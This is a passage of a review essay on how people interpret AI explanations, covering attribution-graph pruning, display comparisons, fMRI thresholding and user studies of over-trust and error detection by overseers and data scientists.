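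Causal wording isn't always an error here, because study time probably does affect grades, even though these invented data could not show it. The plots were also deliberately ambiguous, and readers' prior beliefs might influence them less if the pattern were clearer. But a pruned graph with several paths of similar strength is ambiguous too, and readers get most of its meaning from the labels. An auditor who expects a model to be safe may notice the path labeled "harmful request" leading to a refusal and dismiss an odd node beside it as a labeling error, which is plausible because automatic labels are sometimes wrong.

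### Graphs against lists and written explanations

A graph is itself a choice of display, and a few studies have compared graphs with plainer alternatives. *Beyond One Output*, by Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), is particularly useful because it scored people's answers against known facts. Its graphs show a language model's outputs rather than the model's internal computation. Its tool, GROVE, takes many outputs for the same prompt and merges words that are identical or whose similarity passes an adjustable threshold. Each output becomes a path through the merged words, and words that appear in more outputs are larger.

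The researchers compared this graph with a scrolling list of the same answers. Participants recruited online played the role of game designers writing prompts for descriptions of monsters and places. Every participant used both displays. One group judged which of two sets of answers was more diverse. Another answered questions about a single set of 20 answers, such as which name appeared most often or which answer was out of place. A third compared two sets of 20, for example by deciding which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

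| Task | People analyzed | More accurate display | Accuracy gap | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which set is more diverse | 36 | Graph | 12 points | Strongly for the graph |
| Answer questions about one set | 26 | List | 6 points | Split between strong supporters of each |
| Find differences between two sets | 40 | List | 10 points | Spread across the scale |

The graph gave people a better sense of overall variety, and the list was better for details. People's preferences only partly matched their performance. In all three groups, participants favored the graph when asked which display better supported understanding the range and distribution of outputs, although two of the groups had scored higher with the list. These results are compatible because the questions in those two groups were mostly about details, but they show that people can feel they understand a set of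 outputs better with the display that leads them to answer less accurately. Among the 26 people who answered questions about a single set, preference and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.23). The correlation was not statistically significant, though the group was too small to rule out a real link.

The exclusions leave some doubt about the result in the middle row. The study recruited 44 people for that task, but the comparison excludes 18 who ran out of time on one of the displays. If the graph slowed some people more than others, the remaining 26 may not be typical.

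An overseer looking for a rare but dangerous effect needs to see details. In interviews before the experiments, 13 researchers who work with language models said that rare outliers mattered disproportionately for reliability and safety. GROVE's slider fades words found in only a few answers, which makes common patterns easier to see and outliers harder to read. The experiments did not isolate the slider's effect on accuracy.

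It would be hard to give overseers the equivalent of the list, because twenty short descriptions of monsters take a few minutes to read, while a pruned attribution graph can contain hundreds of features, each with its own label and connections. Reif and colleagues found that their graph also became unreadable when answers were long or very different. Most participants liked the idea of seeing both displays together, but the study didn't test whether that improves accuracy.

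Merging nodes in GROVE can also create sentences that the model never wrote. If one answer contains "the old wizard sleeps" and another "a young wizard fights", merging the two wizards into one node creates a path that reads "the old wizard fights". GROVE therefore draws each answer as a continuous colored line, so that readers can follow the real ones. Supernodes create the same problem. If supernode A affects one feature in supernode B, and a different feature in B affects supernode C, the diagram shows a path from A to C that may not exist in the model. Readers can't check whether the path is real if the diagram shows only a single arrow between supernodes.

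Other researchers have tried replacing the graph with words. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules that describe how a graph neural network classifies nodes. The researchers showed 60 people five explanations, each as both text and a subgraph, and asked which form they preferred. Participants chose the text in 200 of 300 cases. One question used a small, simple subgraph to check that people weren't just choosing text out of habit. The vote on that question was 36 to 24, which is not a statistically significant preference. People may therefore prefer text mostly because it avoids large, dense graphs.

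The participants reported only their preferences, so the survey doesn't show whether they understood the model any better. Turning a graph into text also doesn't remove the thresholds. Under one written rule, a node outside the house-shaped groups in an artificial dataset has at least six neighbors that are also outside, and a reader can't tell what happens at five. Across the eight datasets, the rules matched the model's predictions for 78% to 93% of the nodes tested, so even a clear rule would sometimes misstate what the model predicts.

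In one case from the same paper, text and graphs worked well together. A model had to identify inactive users in a network where inactive users connect mainly to active ones. The written rule stated the opposite, that inactive users have inactive neighbors. Armgaan and colleagues then drew the neighborhoods of some inactive users, once with the true labels and once with the model's predictions. The model had wrongly classified the neighbors as inactive too. The graphs were needed to confirm that the rule accurately described the model's mistake. Armgaan and colleagues had built the tool, however, and had the true labels, which an overseer may lack.

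*GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) adds a written narrative to the explanation graph. The language model GPT-4o writes it from the subgraph and feature scores that GNNExplainer produces. Cedro and Martens limit the subgraph to seven nodes and the list to seven features. They base this limit on a 1956 theory about how many pieces of information people can hold in mind, not on the importance of the eighth node.

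Twenty machine learning researchers and practitioners rated the graph with its scores, the narrative, and the combination on a five-point scale, but the study didn't test what they had understood. Ratings for understandability averaged 3.3 for the graph, 4.3 for the narrative and 4.4 for the combination. Ratings for how convincing the explanation was averaged 3.2, 3.8 and 4.1. The combination scored significantly higher than the graph alone on all eight questions, including one about trust, and 19 of the 20 participants called the narratives a useful addition.

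The published examples give some reason for caution. In one, a model predicts from statistics and Twitter connections that a basketball player has a high salary. According to the narrative, small forwards "often command higher salaries" because of their versatility. GNNExplainer had only identified the player's position as important, so the reason came from the language model. The most heavily weighted connection in the subgraph was to a player with a low salary, which is at least puzzling. This connection gets only a passing mention in the narrative, followed by three well-paid connections that fit the prediction. A reader who saw only the graph might have focused on the mismatch.

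Such ratings could rise because people understand more or because a fluent story leaves them with fewer questions. Only a test with right and wrong answers can distinguish these explanations. Of the graph studies here, only *Beyond One Output* included such a test, in which the better display depended on the question.

### Showing weak results faintly

Designers can compromise between hiding a weak effect and drawing it at full strength. Brain researchers have long debated one such compromise, and they can compare the options on the same data.

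Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. For each small cube of the brain, called a voxel, software computes a statistic indicating the strength of evidence for a response. By convention, published images color only the voxels whose statistic exceeds a threshold. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) call this opaque thresholding and argue instead for transparent thresholding, which shows results above the threshold in full color with an outline and lets weaker results fade gradually.

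In one of their examples, opacity falls with the square of the statistic. With a threshold of 3, a voxel at 2.7 would have an opacity of (2.7/3)², or 81%. One at 1.5 would have 25%, and one at 0.3 would be almost invisible at 1%. Readers can therefore see which results narrowly missed the threshold, and the outline still marks those that passed.

Hiding results below a threshold can make very different patterns of brain activity look identical. In one example, an opaque image shows a single active cluster on the right side, and four different sets of results would all produce it. In the first, the left side responds almost as strongly. In the second, it responds in the opposite direction, and in the third it barely responds at all. The fourth has scattered patches that suggest noise or a scanning artifact. An explanation graph with one surviving path is ambiguous in the same way, because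 the pruned paths may support it, oppose it or be absent.

The best-known evidence comes from NARPS, a project described in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Seventy teams analyzed the same brain scans of 108 people, and each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular region was active. The teams disagreed on most of the questions, and their thresholded images overlapped little. Many people have cited the project as evidence that fMRI results depend on who analyzes them.

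Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) re-examined the teams' results with the weak effects left in. They concluded that the variation was mainly "a varied strength of agreement rather than disagreement". For example, suppose one team's statistics for three regions are 3.2, 2.0 and 1.0, and another team's are 2.8, 1.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the first team's image has one active region and the second team's has none. The overlap is zero, although both teams found the same pattern.

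*Go Figure* shows this for nine of the teams. With an opaque threshold of 3, several images are nearly or completely empty and the set looks inconsistent. When weaker results are faded instead of hidden, most of the images share a pattern, but not all. Of three nearly empty images, two turn out to have patterns like the others and one has hardly any response. A poster from the earlier re-analysis, *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them*, also reports a few teams whose results had the opposite sign.

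The size of this agreement depends partly on how the researchers measured it. They calculated how much the colored areas overlapped for the thresholded images, but used correlation for the full results. Correlation ignores overall strength, so it would still be a perfect 1 if every value from one team were half that of another. The re-analysis shows that most teams agreed about where the brain responded but still disagreed about how strongly. That difference in strength may matter to someone who needs a yes-or-no answer. According to a commentary included in *The Failure of Blobology*, asking for yes-or-no answers itself partly caused the teams' divergence.

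The re-analyses by Mahale, Parekh and others, which found low overlap between explanation graphs, also compared only what remained after thresholding. Some of the disagreement may be of this milder kind, in which an edge ranks just above the cut-off in one analysis and just below it in another. Comparing the full sets of edge scores would show how much of it is. Such small differences in rank couldn't explain all of the disagreement, since in some pairs of circuits the computation was in different layers.

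Thresholded images are also sensitive to small changes in the data. When *Go Figure* removed one person from a group of about 47, the number of active clusters fell by 25% in one case and rose by 18% in another. One cluster disappeared and then came back as the group shrank further. With the faint results visible, the images remained very similar even for a group of 17, although the number of outlined clusters still changed.

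Hard thresholds limit false positives, which are a risk in fMRI because the signals are noisy and a scan involves a very large number of tests. If a brain had 50,000 voxels and no real activity, a threshold of p = 0.001 would still produce about 50 false detections. In one demonstration, researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity, which disappeared once they corrected for the number of tests. Displaying all the results that fail the threshold seems to bring the false positives back.

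Taylor and colleagues reply that the outlines still mark the results that passed, so the standard of evidence doesn't change. They also argue that showing weak results can expose false positives. They scanned another salmon and displayed its weak results, which formed a noisy pattern unrelated to the fish's anatomy. Seeing that pattern would make readers suspicious of a cluster that passed the test by luck, which they would take for a real finding if the background were blank.

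Their critics also worry about clutter. Some researchers say that the extra regions complicate the story or leave too much to discuss, and some clinicians want definite regions. Taylor and colleagues reply that researchers needn't discuss everything they show, and that a clinician's judgment of the evidence is better than a cut-off. They accept that a surgeon may sometimes need a yes-or-no image, which software can still produce from the full results. They are less convinced by the practice of publishing a thresholded figure and putting the complete data online, because few readers will download the data and first impressions last. The same objection applies to an interactive attribution graph that accompanies a simplified diagram.

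Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) have since published their case for transparent thresholding in *Nature Methods*, and many software packages now support it. But their evidence concerns the images, and they did not test whether readers draw better conclusions from them. The saliency experiment offers some indirect support, since people who saw shading responded more to true alignment than people who saw masks did. However, shading also made them more willing to accept maps that covered too much, so readers could give faint results more credence than they deserve.

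It is hard to predict how fading would work in an attribution graph, because weak edges differ from weak results in a brain image. A weak brain-imaging result is uncertain because another scan might not reproduce it, whereas the same software will compute the same value for an edge each time it is given the same prompt. Random false positives are therefore less of a concern, but the edge may still misrepresent the original model, and its score may change with a different prompt.

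Clutter is a much bigger problem for graphs than for voxel images, where a faint color takes up no extra room because every voxel already has a place in the picture. Restoring an edge to a graph adds another line, and an attribution graph can have millions of edges. Designers could reasonably use fading to show the nodes just below the threshold, or the inputs to one node that a reader has selected. They could not show everything this way, so they would still have to choose a second threshold for what is too faint to draw.

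## Experiments on trust and error detection

Even a reader who sees a display accurately can draw the wrong conclusion about the model behind it. An explanation is useful to an overseer if it leads them to accept the model's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones. Researchers have tested this with saliency maps, written explanations and the formulas of simple models. None of the experiments below used attribution graphs. Many involved AI models far weaker than today's, so the results are evidence about how people read explanations, not about what current models can do.

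### What people learn from saliency maps

In *How explainable AI affects human performance*, Romy Müller compared the results of 68 user studies. Of these, 47 measured how well people performed with and without saliency maps. Maps improved performance in 26 studies, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find that maps helped in one condition and hurt in another. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

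Whether the maps helped depended heavily on the task. They rarely helped people classify images, and any benefit came when the AI was right. They helped more often when people had to judge the AI itself, for example by working out whether it relied on a caption instead of the object in the picture, and then mostly when the AI was wrong. This is encouraging for overseers, whose job is to judge the AI.

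The benefit was limited, though. In two of the studies, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, but they didn't reject it outright. In one study, maps helped people notice when a model relied on an accidental clue, but not when it had been trained on wrong labels or had some random weights. In those last two cases, people tended to ignore the maps and rely on the predicted labels.

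Müller's explanation is that a map shows which parts of an image the model uses but not what it recognizes there. If a model confuses two similar species of fox, the map may highlight the same part of the animal whether the answer is right or wrong. Some researchers combined maps with information about what the model had recognized in each area, and people did better with the combination than with maps alone. This favors attribution graphs, because their labeled features give some idea of what the model has recognized, provided the labels are right.

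The most worrying problem was over-trust. When a map highlights a sensible area, people tend to infer that the prediction is correct. Several studies found that maps increased agreement with the AI without making people more accurate. In one, maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images. In another, people who saw maps agreed more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

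In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could tell from a saliency map what a model relied on. They trained networks to recognize cabs, cucumbers and zebras in captioned pictures, some with captions that were always right and others with unreliable captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each one depended on the picture or the caption.

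Fifty people used saliency maps from two of these networks to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They correctly identified the more important input only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Their conclusions also depended on which of two methods produced the maps, since whenever one method led them to the right answer, the other did not.

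Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative to saliency maps called TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a prediction. TCAV's scores closely matched the results on pictures without captions. They did not ask people to interpret those scores, so the experiment shows a weakness of saliency maps but does not show that readers would do better with TCAV.

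Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked whether people lose trust in a model when its explanations are obviously bad. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Most also saw an AI model's prediction, and some saw a saliency map as well. There were three kinds of map. Strong maps came from the model that made the predictions, spurious maps came from another model that had learned to use background brightness, and random maps were unrelated to the photograph.

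| What participants saw | Average error (years) | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 | – |
| With a strong map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| With a spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| With a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The predictions improved accuracy, but adding any kind of map made no significant difference. Introducing the AI as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, gave the same average error as the strong maps. Participants also rated how easy to understand and how reasonable the explanations seemed. Random maps scored well above the middle of the scale, even though they often highlighted the background.

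Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, which the researchers measured by how close people's guesses stayed to the model's prediction. But the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate loss of trust, since the confidence intervals showed that random maps could have moved guesses as much as 1.48 years further from the prediction. Every prediction came from the same fairly good model, so participants who ignored a bad map and followed the prediction weren't making a mistake. One participant wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognizing features "but the ages sound mostly correct".

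That attitude is sensible when people can compare the prediction with a face. An overseer looking for hidden behavior can't make that comparison, and a nonsensical explanation may be the only warning. The result is worrying mainly because so many people found nothing wrong with the random maps.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found slightly more positive results. Experts who saw saliency maps in addition to other explanations were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those who did not. The study had few participants, though, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

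### Simpler models and simplified pictures

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better judgments when there is less to understand. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Some could see the model's formula and others could not. Everyone saw the same apartment descriptions and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

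In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Participants who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing the prediction. That formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which people can roughly work out in their heads. Participants who saw the eight-feature formula had the most trouble guessing the prediction.

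Participants who understood the model better did not make more effective use of it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula deviated from the model's predictions about as much as those who knew only that the predictions came from a model with eight features.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, even though they are of little use in a one-bedroom apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. In the third, the two groups did not differ. Participants in that experiment had estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, which may have led them to notice the odd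 layout.

The fourth experiment tested whether the formula was distracting people from the apartment. Without a warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits the researchers' theory of information overload. Transparency therefore did not always harm error detection, and a one-line message could largely undo the harm.

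These experiments don't necessarily support pruning. The shorter, two-feature formula was easier to understand, but it fully described a simple model, while a pruned graph only partly describes a complex one.

The researchers gave both apartment models the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, and the larger model had six more features. If a designer hid those six, the display would show exactly the smaller model's formula and would mislead readers about the larger model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the first ten test apartments, so a reader could predict the larger model well and would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The models gave different predictions for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and there the reader would be wrong without knowing why.

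Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found that 1,000 participants became less accurate at working out a model's behavior as the number of operations required increased. The tasks included predicting what the model would do if its input changed slightly. This too is evidence for simpler models. Pruning removes steps from the drawing but not from the model, so a reader could follow every displayed step correctly and still predict the wrong output.

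*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a picture that doesn't match its model. The researchers simulated an AI that classified line charts using one part of each line, so they knew exactly what a faithful explanation would highlight. Each of the 200 participants saw highlighting that overlapped the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practiced on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without it.

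People predicted the AI less well when the highlighting was 70% or 55% faithful than when it was 100% faithful. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so a small loss of faithfulness may do little harm, but this experiment can't establish that. The effect also varied between people. Less faithful highlighting reduced the number of people who predicted the AI accurately, and even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance.

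The results also suggest that readers can't rely on their own sense of understanding. Participants' ratings of their understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Some participants predicted the AI's behavior well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. An auditor with the same misunderstanding could pass a test of understanding on familiar cases and then be wrong about an unfamiliar one.

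The percentages are not comparable to pruning thresholds, because the researchers changed which part of a line was highlighted instead of removing weak effects. But the design would suit explanation graphs well. Researchers could build a small model whose workings they know, prune its graph at several levels, and ask people to predict its behavior.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

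Average accuracy can hide what people do when the model is wrong, which is the outcome that matters most in a safety review. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) examined this separately in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. Six radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. For 12 nodules, they saw only the model's prediction. For another 12, they also saw scores for visual attributes such as roundness, and for the last 12, they saw example images as well. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong about half of them, far more often than it normally is.

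The radiologists were most accurate with the fullest explanation when the model was right, but they were less accurate with it when the model was wrong. Scores alone made little difference in those cases. Confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise with the amount of explanation. Even so, most radiologists said the attribute scores had helped them determine malignancy.

This is weak evidence because there were only six readers. The study also used different nodules for each type of display, and some may have been harder to judge. The radiologists saw flat images instead of the three-dimensional scans they normally use, which might have made them more willing to defer to the model.

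*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a larger medical study with broadly similar results. In it, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased AI gave them predictions with explanations. The explanations did not help them recognize the bias. The drop combines the effects of the bias and the explanations, so it doesn't show that adding explanations lowered accuracy further.

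Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) found in *Play MNIST For Me!* that even an accurate explanation can make an error look better. They showed 349 people a model's readings of handwritten digits. To explain an answer, they displayed the three most similar images from the model's training data. For example, if the model had read a 6 as a 0, people might see three zeros that looked like sixes.

On a five-point scale of correctness, people rated the system's wrong answers 1.82 on average with these examples and 1.62 without them. In a second experiment, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Ratings of right answers and overall trust in the system did not change. The effect is small, and people still recognized the errors, as expected with digits that anyone can read. But explaining why a model made a mistake can make the mistake seem more reasonable. An attribution graph could do the same for unsafe behavior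 by showing an understandable path that leads to it.

AI systems often combine several kinds of evidence, and designers can show what each kind contributed. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications, and this verdict was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, a separate verdict from each kind of evidence, or both.

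| Display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions rose by about five percentage points between the first row and the last, but people became no better at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted more of both, which raised their accuracy because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. If people accept 10 percentage points more of all advice, they gain 7.5 points of accuracy from the right advice and lose 2.5 from the wrong, for a net gain of 5. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same change in behavior would have lowered their accuracy. Anyone who had followed the AI every time would have scored 75%, more than any of the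 groups.

Adding the separate verdicts clearly reduced how often people rejected wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Adding explanations significantly improved overall accuracy, and the drop in how often people rejected wrong advice, from 40.0% to 37.7%, could be due to chance.

Most of the effect of showing separate verdicts came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. When people could see this agreement, they accepted correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Seeing that the verdicts disagreed barely changed their behavior.

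Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. In many real systems, agreement between separate sources is a sign of accuracy, so participants reasonably treated it as one. But they could not tell from the display whether it was one in this experiment.

Pruning can also make the evidence appear to agree, if it keeps two strong paths that support a refusal and removes the weak ones that oppose it. The car experiment suggests that this would make people more inclined to accept the model's answer, although its participants did not see graphs.

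### When people catch the errors

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce over-trust if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much work as the task.

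In five studies, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Some people also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following it. The researchers measured over-trust as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

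In small and medium mazes, drawing the path made no clear difference. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand, it reduced over-trust and improved accuracy. The benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace step by step themselves.

Another study varied the benefit of catching an AI's mistakes by paying people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, someone who catches every mistake earns an average of 12.5 cents more per maze at the higher rate, but a quarter of a cent more at the lower one. As expected from these incentives, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate.

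Overseers usually have much more at stake than 50 cents, which should encourage them to check a model's outputs. But the expected gain from checking any one output shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. With an error rate of 1%, a reviewer must check 100 outputs on average to find one mistake, and may reasonably stop checking regularly. In the digit experiments, too, people trusted the classifier most when it made the fewest errors.

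Newer experiments with other tasks partly support the idea that ease of checking matters. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes an AI that answers questions about documents and draws a rectangle around the place where it found the answer. Checking an answer takes little effort because the reader only has to look inside the rectangle. In its developers' test, people reliably told right answers from wrong ones. The developers also concluded that the explanations did not cause blind trust, but they based this on participants saying they would double-check answers, which is weaker evidence than observing whether they do.

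*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate on visual puzzles, while an added explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people who saw explanations written by a language model were the most likely to agree with the AI's right answers and to correct its wrong ones. This may be because people can compare a written argument with the text of the question, but the experiment did not isolate this effect.

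But written explanations don't always help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged claims with help from an AI. Explanations of the AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not significantly change over-trust compared with no explanation (p = 0.307), although people rated both kinds as more helpful than none. As in the radiology study, people's opinions of the explanations did not reliably indicate whether the explanations helped them catch errors.

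*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than the more common test of how well an explanation helps them predict the model's answers. Someone could predict exactly what price a model will give an apartment with many bathrooms and still not realize that the price is too high. The paper's tests suggest that people need outside information suited to the subject, beyond the model's own account of its reasoning, to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

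Attribution graphs often lack that kind of information. A reader can check each step of the graph from Dallas to Texas to Austin against a map, but an auditor who sees a path from "harmful request" to a refusal can't confirm from the graph that the model would refuse a differently worded request. Checking for a missing effect is even harder, since it can mean lowering the threshold, reading hundreds more labels and testing features in the full model. The effort involved seems closer to that of checking the written directions than the line drawn on the maze.

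One of the maze studies compared two ways of displaying an error. One version stopped drawing the AI's path where it went through a wall, and the other drew the whole path but colored the part beyond the wall blue. Stopping the path reduced over-trust compared with giving no explanation, but it wasn't clearly better than showing an ordinary path. The blue marking worked better than stopping the path, and people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate may not be zero.

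The blue line and the warning about bathrooms both worked by directing people's attention to the problem, which required knowing where the problem was. The maze software could detect when a path crossed a wall, and the researchers in the apartment study had picked the unusual apartments themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases automatically. For an attribution graph, software could at least mark each node that gets much of its input from error nodes or pruned nodes, because it can calculate that share without knowing what the missing parts do. The mark would show an auditor where the graph is incomplete, but not whether the missing part is dangerous.

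## Observations of practitioners reading explanations

Many of the experiments on trust gave simplified tasks to people who don't build AI models. Professionals might do better, because they know how models go wrong and can run their own checks. To find out, several research groups have watched, interviewed or surveyed data scientists.

Observing practitioners at work reveals habits that accuracy scores don't, such as which plots they open and how they explain odd results to themselves. But a dozen participants are too few to establish how common a mistake is, and without a comparison group, researchers can't tell whether the display caused it. Participants also face no consequences for approving a bad model, so they may be less careful than they would be at work. Most of these studies used tools that show attributions as bars, scatter plots or shaded tables rather than as graphs with nodes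 and edges.

### Problems planted in the data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into a task and watched 11 people at a large technology company try it. Each participant received 1994 census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

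Six participants used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so software can plot each one. The other five used SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for a more complex model's prediction among its inputs.

| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Gave 10% of the high earners the average age, 38 | 4 of 11 |
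| Duplicate categories | Put federal employees under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

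The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. Participants could also answer the last two questions from general knowledge of data science. The first four problems were in the data itself, and the 11 participants noticed them in 11 of 44 cases.

The redundant inputs resemble a concept split among several features in an attribution graph, since each copy gets only part of the credit. Only three participants noticed this, even though they could see both copies, and pruning a graph might remove all of the split features from the reader's view.

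The missing ages produced a visible spike in the plots at 38. One participant was "not sure why" but decided that it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. Another ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong, but the test used the same altered data and so reproduced the error. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

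Some participants trusted the tools because the tools were popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The design of the plots also caused errors. Their axes covered different ranges. One participant complained about this, but many others overlooked it and misjudged how much each input had contributed. Two participants, by contrast, made little use of the tools because the plots didn't give them the kind of explanation they expected.

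### Approving a model with a scrambled explanation

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, using the same data and models. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't ignoring the content altogether. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and they gave the model similar ratings for readiness for use. Few people in any group mentioned suspicions. Across the survey, 18% gave the model a low rating for readiness, 14% gave it a neutral one, and about two-thirds rated it favorably.

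A favorable rating could reflect something other than the explanation. Both models were about 90% accurate on test data, and at least one participant cited the performance figures as the reason to deploy. Others used the plots as support, often by making up a story to fit them. One participant, looking at a genuine explanation, thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit.

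Few participants understood what the plots measured. For plots that explained a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the axis that showed the scores, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. For the other two kinds of plot, only 1.9% described it accurately. Participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. A reader could make a similar mistake with edge weights in an attribution graph by taking a thick edge for a high probability.

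### Ready-made plots and good-enough answers

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) looked for a reason for this behavior, starting from bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Their study was a controlled experiment, so it gives better evidence about causes than observation does.

In the experiment, 119 practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. One group had no explanation tools and started with ordinary code and hints for producing plots. The other groups had either ready-made plots or an interactive dashboard.

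| Tool | Minutes spent | Correct answers | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

People with tools finished much faster but got fewer answers right. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%, and people with tools scored barely higher.

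The researchers conclude that the tools led people to pick answers that merely looked plausible. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that accuracy fell. Three of the five options were plausible by the researchers' definition, so guessing would produce a plausible answer 60% of the time. The groups with tools chose one 55% to 65% of the time. Their answers are therefore not enough to tell whether the plots persuaded them or they barely looked.

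Participants without tools also had to find and write code, so they didn't spend all their extra time thinking. Kaur and colleagues suspect that this work kept them engaged. The researchers had expected the interactive dashboards to have the same effect, but people found the dashboards tiring and did no better with them than with fixed plots. Letting readers explore an attribution graph and adjust its pruning may therefore not be enough to make them investigate it.

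### Whether expertise protects against over-trust

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and gave the models lower ratings for deployment. They were also less confident that the models were reasonable, though the correlation was weak (−0.27). In the 2024 experiment, experience slightly reduced how often people chose the wrong answer that a quick look at the plots suggested, but it did not reduce the general tendency to settle for a plausible answer.

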